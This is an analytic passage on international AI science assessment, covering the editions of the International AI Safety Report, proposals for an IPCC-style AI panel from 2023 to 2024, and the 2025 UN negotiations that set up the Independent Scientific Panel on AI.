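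The first full edition followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. The number of experts had grown to 96, and the same 30 countries had nominated advisers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft were now among the reviewers, along with Zhipu, a Chinese developer. Writing stopped on 5 December 2024, and the text was already dated when it was published less than two months later. In the interval, OpenAI had released test results for a new model, o3, which did much better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio (2025) added a chair's note to the *International AI Safety Report* to warn that AI had gained capabilities since the writing ended.

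Bengio's team therefore began publishing short updates between editions. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first Key Update, which covered new capabilities and their implications for risks. The second followed in November and covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio calls the first a "bridge" to the next full edition in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

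That edition appeared on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in India (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed. The writers narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do, and dropped the earlier sections on bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained that careful analysis was especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the new UN AI Panel.

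| Edition | Experts | Countries nominating advisers | United States | China | Company reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 | 30 | Yes | Yes | No |
| First full edition, January 2025 | 96 | 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Over 100 | 29 | No | Yes | Yes |

### The United States leaves and China stays

The 2026 list of nominating countries is the 2025 list without the United States, which leaves 29. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) give the same number in their summary of the 2026 edition. Both Key Updates counted 30 countries, so the United States probably dropped out after November 2025. That fits Bengio's account that American officials commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

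It is not clear why they declined. The Department of Commerce, where the previous American adviser worked, did not answer a request for comment. The edition came out less than a month after President Trump ordered withdrawal from the IPCC and 65 other bodies, so the refusal may have had more to do with international commitments in general than with the draft's content. The administration also had little to gain from signing, because it could read the report either way.

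The refusal did not delay publication, since the chair needs no government's consent. In a body run by consensus, a major power that remains a member and objects can stop the work, as the IPCC's members have learned from their dispute over the timetable. Researchers at American universities still helped write the report. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it, as they had the 2025 edition, and OpenAI joined them. But the report lost a formal link to the government with the most direct authority over those companies.

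China has nominated an adviser for every edition. Two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, have also been senior advisers since the interim version. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported on the 2026 edition and quoted Bengio and one of the lead writers, Stephen Clare. But Zhipu is no longer among the company reviewers, and the 2026 list includes no other Chinese developer. The Chinese government has given its recognition in the least demanding form available, by taking a seat on a panel that cannot commit it to anything, while the United States turned down the same offer.

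### How far governments recognise the report

Formal endorsement has come mainly through the summits. Each edition opens with forewords from a British minister and a minister of the country hosting the next summit (South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026). Ministers from only four governments have publicly supported the report in this way, while the other nominating countries have each put forward an expert. Scholefield and colleagues say that 33 countries contributed to the first full edition, but that figure seems to include the EU, the OECD and the UN.

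Taking part costs a government very little, and Britain has done much of the administrative work. Of the 14 secretariat members listed in the 2026 edition, nine work for Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, and five work for Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The report is therefore safe from the kind of budget dispute that nearly stopped the IPCC, but it depends heavily on Britain's willingness to continue, and its original mandate ran for only about a year.

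There is little evidence that governments use the report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026*, a web page updated in June 2026, presents the findings and names the country's adviser, Liming Zhu. In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published*, Antonio Krüger, the German adviser, cites the report in calling for a German AI safety institute, but he helped with the report, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of how ministers see it. Scholefield and colleagues draw on the 2025 edition in proposing a treaty on AI safety, but they are researchers arguing for a policy. These uses fall far short of those of the radiation committee's findings, which underpin the IAEA's safety standards, though the committee has had seventy years to reach that position and the AI report has had less than three.

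### Speed and depth against breadth

The best argument for using a small group is that AI changes quickly. The 2026 International AI Safety Report states that AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Agents can now complete much longer tasks. Pouget and colleagues put the IPCC's usual cycle at five to seven years, so an assessment of AI's current abilities on that schedule would be out of date when it was published. Bengio's group produced the interim version of its report in six months, partly because it did not have to negotiate the text with governments.

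Independence also lets the writers address questions that governments would find hard to approve. The 2026 edition includes specific scenarios and forecasts of how capabilities might develop, based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. If a plenary had to approve the report, governments could argue over each probability. Pouget and colleagues wanted a report led by scientists to continue alongside a separate UN one. They add that the knowledgeable staff of Britain's institute were a significant help and that the UN would struggle to match them.

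Companies' limited disclosure restricts how deep an assessment can go, however many countries take part. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15, according to the article on the OECD's website, which also cites a review finding that major developers published almost no information on their systems' effects. Pouget and colleagues note that the interim version relied on published sources and had no means of using confidential company data. Company reviewers can correct mistakes in a draft, but they have no duty to give the writers new information.

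The main objection is that the group does not represent the world. Pouget and colleagues describe the countries involved as largely high-income, and about two-thirds of the original 30 are rich by the World Bank's measure. Only three, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, are in Africa. But the group is broader when measured by population. Brazil, China, India and Indonesia have nominated advisers, and more than half of the world's people live in the countries on the list.

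The early IPCC was also small, with only 35 governments at its first session, so size alone does not make the advisory panel weaker. But any member of the WMO could have sent someone in 1988, whereas seats on the advisory panel went to governments that Britain had invited to a summit. The 163 UN members without a seat could not have taken one even if they had wanted to. The rules call for a review of the membership after each summit, but no country has joined since the interim version of the report.

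Which countries take part also affects what a report covers. Pouget and colleagues point out that many governments, including those of China and France as well as poorer countries, worry less about the dangers of advanced AI than about missing its economic benefits. A report confined to risks can seem to them to reflect other people's priorities. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote a foreword to the 2026 edition, supported its work on safety but linked safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Bengio's team has chosen not to widen the report to meet such concerns, and the 2026 edition leaves fairness, human rights and other broad effects of AI to bodies such as the UN AI Panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

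## Proposals for an AI counterpart to the IPCC and the objections to them, 2023 to 2024

Between July 2023 and September 2024, researchers, technology executives and a UN advisory group each proposed a permanent science panel for AI. All three cited the IPCC as a model, but only the researchers wanted governments as members. Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report in the same period, but only for about a year and with countries it had chosen to invite. Critics of the proposed panels argued that AI was a much harder subject for such a body than climate change. They were right on several points, although the IPCC had faced most of the same difficulties in a milder form.

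### Three designs

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described four bodies that governments might create. One would set safety standards, another would share access to AI systems, and a third would carry out joint safety research. The fourth, a Commission on Frontier AI, would be an intergovernmental panel. The paper's eleven authors included Bengio, who took charge of the safety report a few months later, and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

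The commission's experts would assess opportunities as well as risks, including capabilities with both civilian and harmful uses, and the effects of regulation on innovation. Ho and colleagues argued that even experts disagreed about where AI was heading, and that some dangers might require international action before they appeared. They thought governments would struggle to prepare for such dangers without a widely accepted account of how the technology might develop. But they doubted that a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus, and thought less formal advisory panels might cope better with rapid change.

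Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a narrower proposal in October. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), they called for an International Panel on AI Safety that would track which models existed, what they could do and where they might be in three years. The panel would do no research of its own and propose no policies. Its leaders would be computer scientists and researchers "rather than political appointees or diplomats".

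Eight days later they published a fuller outline with five more people, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) called for the panel to develop benchmarks where the field had no agreed measures, and to protect companies' secrets so that companies would share detailed information. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also favoured a body like the IPCC, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

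The proposed panel would have resembled the IPCC but without member governments. Suleyman and Schmidt admired the IPCC for staying out of primary research, but its member governments also choose its subjects, elect its leaders and approve its summaries. The longer outline left "achieving broad international buy-in" for further discussion, although the IPCC had achieved this through government membership.

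The proposal also had a credibility problem because Suleyman and Amodei led companies whose products the panel would assess. Spiked's *AI hysteria is out of control* (2023) argued that a panel of AI experts would not be impartial, since the experts themselves were making some of the most outlandish claims. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake* also criticized the IPCC itself, calling its reports "supposedly authoritative".

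The third proposal came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which the UN Secretary-General convened in October 2023. The body had 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity, according to the UN web page for its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). The report recommended an independent expert panel of 30 to 50 members, with an initial term of three to five years. Governments would nominate some members, and others would nominate themselves. The panel would publish an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also publish quarterly digests on uses of AI for development, and extra reports when new risks emerged.

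The Advisory Body considered the IPCC, IPBES and the radiation committee, and concluded that none was "perfectly suited" to AI. It argued for a UN panel mainly on grounds of legitimacy. It examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Global Partnership on AI and the Bletchley declaration. The G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries, including 48 of the 54 in Africa, belonged to none. Under its proposal, governments would discuss the panel's findings at a policy dialogue twice a year, but would not approve them. The Advisory Body compared this arrangement to the link between the IPCC and the annual UN climate conference.

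| Proposal | Members | Subject | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI, July 2023 | Governments, with experts in working groups | Opportunities and risks of advanced AI | Assessments of key topics |
| International Panel on AI Safety, October 2023 | Independent experts | Capabilities, safety and security | Regular evaluations and benchmarks |
| UN Advisory Body's panel, September 2024 | 30 to 50 experts in a personal capacity | Opportunities and risks of AI in general | Annual report, quarterly digests, extra reports |

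### A young science without agreed measures

A scientific panel needs existing research to assess. Ho and colleagues noted that 234 scientists from 66 countries had drawn on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment, and that research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce by comparison. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, added that the IPCC had grown out of decades of cooperation among experts, and that the AI field had no comparable history.

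The history of climate assessment partly supports them. The WMO's expert panels of the mid-1970s had too little to report to interest policymakers, and the IPCC came more than ten years later. But with AI, governments were asking for advice before the science had matured. If they had delayed a panel until AI had a literature like the IPCC's, they would have had to rely on companies and the press.

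The lack of agreed measures is a harder objection to answer. Climate scientists can express much of what they know in degrees or tonnes of carbon dioxide, but AI researchers have no equivalent units. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to estimate AI risks. A code of practice under the EU's AI Act nonetheless requires developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods.

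Nuclear engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they can list the ways a reactor might fail. If a reactor can melt down only when a pump and its backup both fail, and each independently has a 1-in-100 chance of failing in a given year, the chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can write such a list for an AI system that people use for almost anything. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University mentions a database at MIT that has grown to 1,600 AI risks. She wants the UN AI Panel to choose measures it can repeat every year, because otherwise governments cannot tell whether their policies are working.

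Supporters of a panel reply that it could help the field mature. Ho and colleagues suggested that it organise conferences, publish research agendas and write a common conceptual framework, as IPBES had done. This would go beyond assessment, as the IPCC did when it worked with the OECD on methods for counting emissions.

A panel can also report disagreement. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, described how IPCC authors who cannot agree use standard terms tied to a scale of likelihood, and may set out rival interpretations. But Bommasani distinguished summarising evidence from forming a consensus, and thought that AI had no established process for forming one. Bommasani considered the International AI Safety Report the best summary available, but thought its authors already had enough to do, and therefore wanted NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference,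 to organise the search for consensus. The conference received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet basic facts, such as what people used AI models for, remained unclear.

A thin literature is most dangerous for an intergovernmental panel. IPCC authors can resist a delegate's wording by pointing to the chapter and the studies behind it. Ho and colleagues warned that if governments nominated the experts for an AI panel, no discipline as robust as climate science would protect the work from political interests. This is a good argument against starting with line-by-line approval, but a much weaker argument against an independent expert panel.

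### Speed and checking

The IPCC takes five to seven years over an assessment, but AI can change greatly within months. To address this, the Advisory Body proposed an annual report with extra reports in between. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes that working groups report every six months and that an expert committee combine their results each year. Velasco and colleagues suggest pairing quick studies of narrow questions with broader reviews.

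The IPCC was quicker at first. Governments approved its first summaries 21 months after its first plenary, but the panel had no formal review rules then.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, makes the case for longer assessment cycles, which leave time for extensive review of drafts. An IPBES assessment, for example, takes about three years. The short thematic briefs that the UN AI Panel may publish between its annual reports receive less scrutiny than the reports themselves.

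Even a yearly report will be out of date on the newest models, as the first full International AI Safety Report was when it was published. It can be more useful on questions whose answers change slowly, such as which countries have the computing power to develop AI or how well outside testers can examine a system. The pace of AI is therefore a reason for a panel to choose its questions carefully and leave news about individual models to shorter updates.

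Faster reports rely more on research that no journal has reviewed, whereas IPCC authors work mainly from peer-reviewed papers. IPBES already uses government and NGO reports when its authors judge them relevant and credible, so an assessment can draw on more than peer-reviewed papers. The International AI Safety Report's writers look for originality, impact and openness about methods and limitations, according to Bommasani.

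A panel that relies on such material has to do the checking a journal would otherwise have done. It could adapt the system public health researchers use to grade evidence by quality, so that readers could tell a well-tested finding from a recent preprint. But grading takes time, and so does reading sources in many languages, which Pouget and colleagues mention as a further burden. A panel that reports every year would have to cover fewer questions or accept weaker evidence on some of them.

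### Evidence that companies hold

The companies that own the newest AI systems know much more about them than anyone else. They hold test results, figures on who uses a model and for what, and records of harm. The Advisory Body noted that the cost of computing had also moved much fundamental research out of universities. Oweke adds that industry funding favours commercial applications over research on effects on society, so even the published literature may underrepresent those effects.

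Suleyman and Schmidt thought a trusted panel would encourage companies to report to it even before any law required them to. Pouget and colleagues preferred that companies give confidential data to an intermediary, such as a government AI safety institute, which would remove sensitive details and combine the data with that of other companies before passing it on. Governments could encourage disclosure by requiring reports or by protecting companies from some of the legal risk. One participant in the workshop behind their paper said companies were interested.

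If disclosure is voluntary, a company can share flattering results and withhold the rest. Outsiders also could not check what the intermediary had removed. A government that distrusted British or American institutes would have little reason to trust data passed through them.

AI companies have no duty to report to an international panel. In the case of climate, government weather services took many of the measurements that the science depends on, and the climate convention obliged countries to report their emissions by comparable methods, even though they too had an interest in the figures. The chemicals panel is a closer comparison because it also depends on data that companies hold.

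### Rivalry between states

Governments see AI as a source of economic and military strength. Roberts and colleagues argue that this makes them less willing to cooperate on it than on many other subjects. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and China wanted civilian advances to serve its armed forces. When the UN Security Council first met on AI, in July 2023, a Chinese delegate said the American restrictions undermined prospects for cooperation.

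Rivalry alone has not prevented science panels. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the radiation committee in 1955 while they were testing nuclear weapons, and both chaired IPCC working groups in 1988. But the radiation committee studied how fallout affected health, which did not require members to reveal how their bombs worked. Knowledge of warming likewise gives no country much advantage over others. An assessment of what the best AI systems can do is more sensitive, because it may show a rival how far behind it is and where to catch up. Studies of AI's effects on jobs or education should be easier for rivals to share.

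The UN dealt with part of the problem by excluding military AI. The UN's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft of the resolution on the UN AI Panel, limits the panel to "the non-military domain". This probably made agreement easier, but the boundary is hard to draw. For example, a system that finds software faults can help a company repair its own programs or an army attack someone else's.

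Roberts and colleagues also objected that international institutions already had overlapping duties, and that new ones could fragment AI governance further. They recommended better coordination among existing organisations, with the OECD supplying expert guidance for the time being. They acknowledged that some states might ignore the OECD's guidance, and that a UN body would be desirable if feasible. The General Assembly created such a body just over a year later. They were therefore too pessimistic about founding a panel, though rivalry could still keep a major power from supporting it.

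### Dangers or missed benefits

Countries also disagreed about what an AI panel should study. Suleyman and Schmidt wanted it to focus on safety and security. The Advisory Body gave weight to "missed uses", meaning benefits people forgo because they lack access to AI or do not trust it. Rich countries also disagreed among themselves. Roberts and colleagues contrast Britain's emphasis on long-term safety with the EU's emphasis on harms already occurring.

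Climate offers the closest parallel to this objection. Brazil and Mexico regarded climate policy as inseparable from development, and disputes between rich and poor countries have continued at the IPCC ever since. The IPCC's three working groups gave each side a part of the assessment that addressed its concerns. Pouget and colleagues proposed separate working groups for AI too, so that a UN report would be useful to countries at every level of AI development.

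Separate groups make room for more subjects, but they do not settle what a joint summary should stress. A broad scope can also lead governments to reject a report. Velasco and colleagues cite an assessment of agricultural science and technology from 2005 to 2008, to which more than 400 experts contributed. The assessment criticised industrial farming and advocated methods closer to natural ecosystems. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final version. An AI panel would run a similar risk if it moved from measuring unequal access to computing power to prescribing how governments should share it.

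Fournier-Tombs also points out that countries face different risks. Countries where few people use AI face less risk from its use, so a single global estimate may mean little to a particular government. She suggests that the UN AI Panel start with global risks and add national ones later. Observatories at the OECD or UNESCO, the UN agency for education and science, could collect data on each country, or governments could assess themselves and report the results. National assessments would be more relevant to each government, but they would vary in quality, and poorer countries would need help to produce them.

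### Why Carnegie and Oxford researchers proposed two reports

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how to meet these conflicting demands. Pouget and 23 colleagues published the resulting paper in August. They concluded that no single process could do everything governments wanted, though they did not necessarily agree on every point.

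They argue that governments are more likely to accept and act on findings that they helped to produce and that address their own priorities. A panel therefore needs many participants and a broad range of subjects, but both slow the work and give governments more to disagree about. Countries worried about advanced AI may also object that covering so many subjects dilutes the discussion of its dangers.

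Keeping up with AI requires a small group of skilled scientists who can quickly judge unreviewed papers and company data, and who are free to publish forecasts that some governments dislike. But governments can more easily ignore work they had no part in. Adding officials to the group would increase its political support but make it slower and less independent.

The IPCC shows that a panel can reconcile some of these aims. Its authors control the chapters and governments control the summary, so it has some scientific independence as well as political commitment. It achieves both by taking years over each assessment. The need for speed therefore makes a single report so difficult, and speed matters more for AI than for climate.

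Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would produce the first, with governments as closely involved as they are in the IPCC. It would cover benefits and many kinds of risk, on a cycle of several years. The discussions themselves would be useful, because participating officials would also work on AI policy at home and in other international bodies. Pouget and colleagues rejected the radiation committee's lighter government involvement. They thought it worked for a committee that studied a stable field and avoided questions of economic benefit, and that neither condition held for AI.

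Independent scientists would write the second report at least once a year and confine it to the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not edit the answers. This would continue the British-led report with a permanent host and secure funding. The authors considered three hosts:

- The new network of government AI safety institutes had technical knowledge, but represented a small group of friendly countries that did not include China.
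- The OECD had long experience of annual expert reports, but most of its 38 members were wealthy, and it generally worked by consensus.
- The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, was more inclusive and independent, but its funding often came project by project.

None was a clear winner. The Science Council's non-governmental status counted in its favour, although the same status had helped to keep its predecessor, ICSU, out of the IPCC's founding.

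The two reports would share advisers and joint events, and the UN might formally request the scientists' report as evidence for its own. But neither report would have to be held back for the other or changed to agree with it. Even without a formal link, a good outside report could influence the UN, as the British government's 2006 Stern Review of the economics of climate change had done.

One weakness of the plan is that each government could cite whichever report suited it if the reports disagreed. The UN report could also face the delays that affect the IPCC. Pouget and colleagues admitted that copying the IPCC might be too ambitious, since later panels had not matched its influence. If only one process were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable.

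In 2025 the Oxford initiative suggested a way to combine expert drafting and political approval in one body. An expert committee would write an annual report, and an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes or change the wording by a two-thirds vote. The council would approve the whole report by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. This resembles the majority rule that Agrawala had suggested for the IPCC in 1997, and both have the drawback that outvoted members could more easily disown the result.

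Governments adopted only part of the two-report plan. The UN AI Panel covers AI broadly, and Bengio and colleagues have narrowed the safety report to risks at the frontier of AI, so the two reports divide the subject roughly as the paper recommended. But independent experts write both reports, and governments don't have to approve the text of either.

### The commitment in the Global Digital Compact

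While outsiders debated designs, governments were negotiating the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, in talks led by Sweden and Zambia. The first draft included an International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance, according to CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available*. The Advisory Body published its final report later, in September 2024, so it probably influenced the Compact mainly through its interim report, which had made a similar recommendation.

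In resolution 79/1, the General Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that governments clashed over cross-border data flows and military uses of technology, and that some were unhappy with the final text. But the Compact committed the Assembly, which includes all UN members, to both the panel and the dialogue. Canada and France had proposed the idea of a panel six years earlier.

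The decision left governments to negotiate most of the panel's design, including how many members it would have, who would choose them and what part governments would play in its work. The panel's name had gained the word "Independent" since the first draft, but governments had yet to agree how independent it should be from them, from companies and from the UN itself.

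## Negotiating the UN AI Panel, January to August 2025

Governments started designing the AI panel in January 2025, and their positions were nearly the reverse of those in the 1980s. In 1986 the United States had wanted governments to take over climate assessment from independent scientists. In 2025 developing countries asked for a panel run by governments, while the EU, Britain and other rich states insisted on independent experts. The rich states won most of this argument, so the panel has no plenary and governments do not approve its reports.

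Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to the UN, led the talks as co-facilitators, chairing the sessions and writing the drafts. The same resolution had to set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which the panel would present its report to governments, companies and civil society. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists twelve sessions for governments and two for everyone else. Rahimi-Midani (2025), in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, complains that the two lasted only a couple of hours each.

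### Independent experts or a government body

On 28 February, the co-facilitators issued an outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It proposed a panel of independent experts, with no separate body for governments. A selection committee would oversee an open nomination process. The experts would assess AI's opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks at least once a year and give early warning of fast-moving technologies.

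The Group of 77, the bloc of 134 developing countries, responded jointly with China on 14 March, asking for a panel much closer to the IPCC (Group of 77, 2025). Government representatives would form a plenary and elect a bureau, while independent scientists would staff the working groups. The group "strongly" rejected the selection committee, which would have nothing to do if governments elected the bureau. It also asked for fellowships or training programmes, like the IPCC's scholarships, and for all member states to be able to see how the panel was funded.

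The group argued that a panel needs political legitimacy as well as scientific credibility, much as Bolin had in the 1980s. It also had a practical reason to want a plenary, where every developing country would have a seat. Most leading AI researchers work in rich countries or in China, so choosing panel members on scientific merit alone would probably leave many developing countries without a member.

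Five days later the co-facilitators published the zero draft, the first full text for negotiation. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), it split the panel into two committees. The Secretary-General would appoint an Expert Committee of 20, which would choose the research areas and oversee all the reports. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee of 40, with seats divided equally among the UN's five regional groups. Members of both committees would serve in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The Advisory Committee would "contribute" to the reports, but the draft left open whether that meant commenting on them, writing them or approving them.

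### Objections from outside government

Civil society groups disliked the Advisory Committee. Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), a letter from seven organisations and three academics and policy researchers, criticised the draft's "government-centric approach" and warned that the committee could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. The signatories also asked that members keep disclosing their interests after appointment and that the UN's human rights office have a defined role. Later drafts included continuing disclosure, but none gave the office a role.

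Technology companies also feared political interference but wanted a different remedy. CCIA (2025), a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, argued that the panel needed members from industry because so much of the expertise was there. It also wanted the panel to build on work at the OECD and in the EU instead of repeating it. American officials had made the same complaint about duplication when they objected to the Canadian and French panel.

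*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), a submission from Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposed giving governments more power by replacing the Advisory Committee with a council of 40 member states. The General Assembly would elect the states for three years, perhaps reserving three or four seats for each region, and would by custom include the leading AI countries. The council would approve the list of experts, none of whom could have direct ties to government or industry, and would make the final decision on the annual report.

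Changing the experts' text would take a two-thirds vote, or 27 states if all 40 took part, so 14 states could protect a finding from the other 26. But the council would also need a two-thirds vote to approve the report as a whole, so the same 14 could block its approval.

Morse and colleagues took the idea of a smaller council from the IAEA, whose board has 35 member states, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, whose council has 36. Neither rich states nor developing countries had much reason to support it. Rich states did not want governments editing the report, and most developing countries would have had no seat on the council at any given time.

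### A plenary that lasted twenty days

The co-facilitators moved towards the Group of 77's position in Revision 1, published on 15 May. A single panel of 40 experts would replace the two committees. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the experts. The Secretary-General would pick ten members of the committee. Governments would nominate and elect the other ten in a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year, discuss the panel's work and give it input.

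This draft came closer than any other to an intergovernmental panel, but its Plenary on AI still fell well short of the IPCC's plenary. The Plenary on AI's listed powers did not include approving reports. The draft also kept a form of the selection committee that the Group of 77 had rejected, but let governments elect half of its members.

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes that they wanted only a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative and governance guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. This account fits Revision 1 better than the group's March statement, which asked for an intergovernmental structure with an elected bureau. Either the group had lowered its demands by May or Oweke understates them. Oweke also says the Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for governments to influence the panel.

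On 4 June the co-facilitators removed the plenary and the appointment committee from the draft resolution. Under Revision 2, as published by the United Nations, the Secretary-General would launch an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. The panel would elect its own chairs and hold one "interactive dialogue" a year with the Assembly, where governments could give their views but not instructions. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) notes that the new draft gave fewer details about the panel and the Dialogue, and required the panel's annual report to be "non-prescriptive".

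Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the draft "a clear regression" and its appointment process more "state-centric". Civil society had reason to regret losing a committee that could have screened candidates independently. But governments also lost control, since they would no longer elect the people who chose the experts, and the Secretary-General gained the most.

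Because the panel had no plenary, governments could not collectively agree on its questions or conclusions, so they could disown its reports more easily than an IPCC summary. But no government could delay a report or a budget by refusing consensus. This protection looked more valuable than it would have a few years earlier, because the IPCC was in the second year of its dispute over a timetable.

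### What developing countries got instead

The co-facilitators, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), sent out Revision 2 with a letter saying that it contained "bridging proposals" and that they planned to start a silence procedure soon after a final consultation on 11 June. But the Group of 77 and China refused to support the draft, as Global Partners Digital reported on 17 June, and called for more help for developing countries to shape their own AI policies and laws. A silence procedure would have failed, so the co-facilitators wrote another revision.

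Under Revision 3, which the United Nations dates to 24 June, the panel would have "balanced geographic representation" and no more than two members of any nationality. It would update the Assembly up to twice a year, as it would have under the abandoned plenary. Donations had to be public, which partly met the demand the Group of 77 had made in March. The Dialogue would discuss how to help developing countries with computing power and skills, and governments would negotiate a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance before they reviewed the Global Digital Compact. The promise of a resolution was a substantial concession to the Group of 77, which had wanted the Dialogue to produce policy recommendations or other firm results.

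The new clause on capacity building provided no money or fellowships. In Revision 3, the Assembly "decides" that the panel and the Dialogue "shall contribute" to capacity building by UN agencies, within the agencies' existing mandates and resources. In Revision 4, it "stresses" that their work "will contribute" and "encourages" the agencies to take it into account. In a UN resolution, "decides" carries more weight than "stresses", and agencies are free to ignore encouragement, but CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) describes the Revision 4 wording as stronger.

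The co-facilitators excluded military AI in steps. The preamble of Revision 2 placed the Compact's commitments in "the non-military domain". Revision 3 applied the limit to the resolution itself, and Revision 4 extended it to everything the panel and the Dialogue did. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists the Revision 3 limit among that draft's main changes. The drafts do not show who asked for the exclusion, but Russia emphasized it most when the Assembly adopted the resolution, saying that other UN forums already dealt with military uses. Global Partners Digital objected that the panel might have to ignore systems with both civilian and military uses, some of which obviously affect human rights.

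Revision 2 only encouraged candidates to disclose "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts of interest. Revision 3 required them to disclose all conflicts but no longer mentioned potential or perceived ones. It also barred UN employees from the panel. According to Oweke, governments widely agreed that large technology companies should not influence the panel, but no draft barred employees of those companies or of governments.

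### The dispute over the secretariat

The panel needed staff to organise its meetings and handle its documents. Oweke explains that UN bodies have overlapping mandates on AI and compete for shrinking donor funds. Some lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at another body's expense, or give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore wanted the UN to provide only administrative and logistical support and stay out of the panel's procedures and the content of its reports.

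The zero draft named three bodies to help support the panel: the UN Secretariat's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), and UNESCO. In March the Group of 77 had not yet settled its view, agreeing only that the UN Secretariat should support the panel in coordination with relevant agencies. Oweke writes that governments were unwilling to give the task to the digital office. The co-facilitators deleted all three names in Revision 2. In Revision 3 they added the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, in which UN bodies with AI mandates work together.

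This kept any one agency from taking over the panel, but left none clearly responsible for it. The Secretary-General would have to assemble a staff from bodies that Oweke describes as rivals.

He would also have to do it "within existing resources", a condition that first appeared in Revision 2. A UN official told the Assembly that the resolution would cost an extra $12,800 in 2025 and between $60,000 and $100,000 a year after that. The estimate left out travel, and nobody could cost the panel's meetings until the panel had decided their format. Britain regretted that governments had to adopt the text without knowing its full cost. The official also warned that carrying out the resolution would depend on the UN having enough cash.

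Voluntary contributions would have to pay for travel. The resolution invites them from companies as well as states and foundations. Governments that wanted the panel to be independent of the technology industry thus allowed it to take the industry's money, provided that the contributions were public.

### Rules left for later

Oweke says governments also could not agree on detailed principles for how the panel should work from day to day, and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The resolution does not specify how the experts should review their drafts, what happens when they disagree, or how to handle a conflict of interest after a member discloses it.

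At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides such matters, and the founders of the chemicals panel had also left them to a plenary. When the co-facilitators removed the Plenary on AI, they removed the obvious body for the job and did not assign the job to anyone else. The 40 experts therefore had to write their own rules after they took office. That suited those who wanted an independent panel, but no government had agreed to the rules by which the panel would judge evidence.

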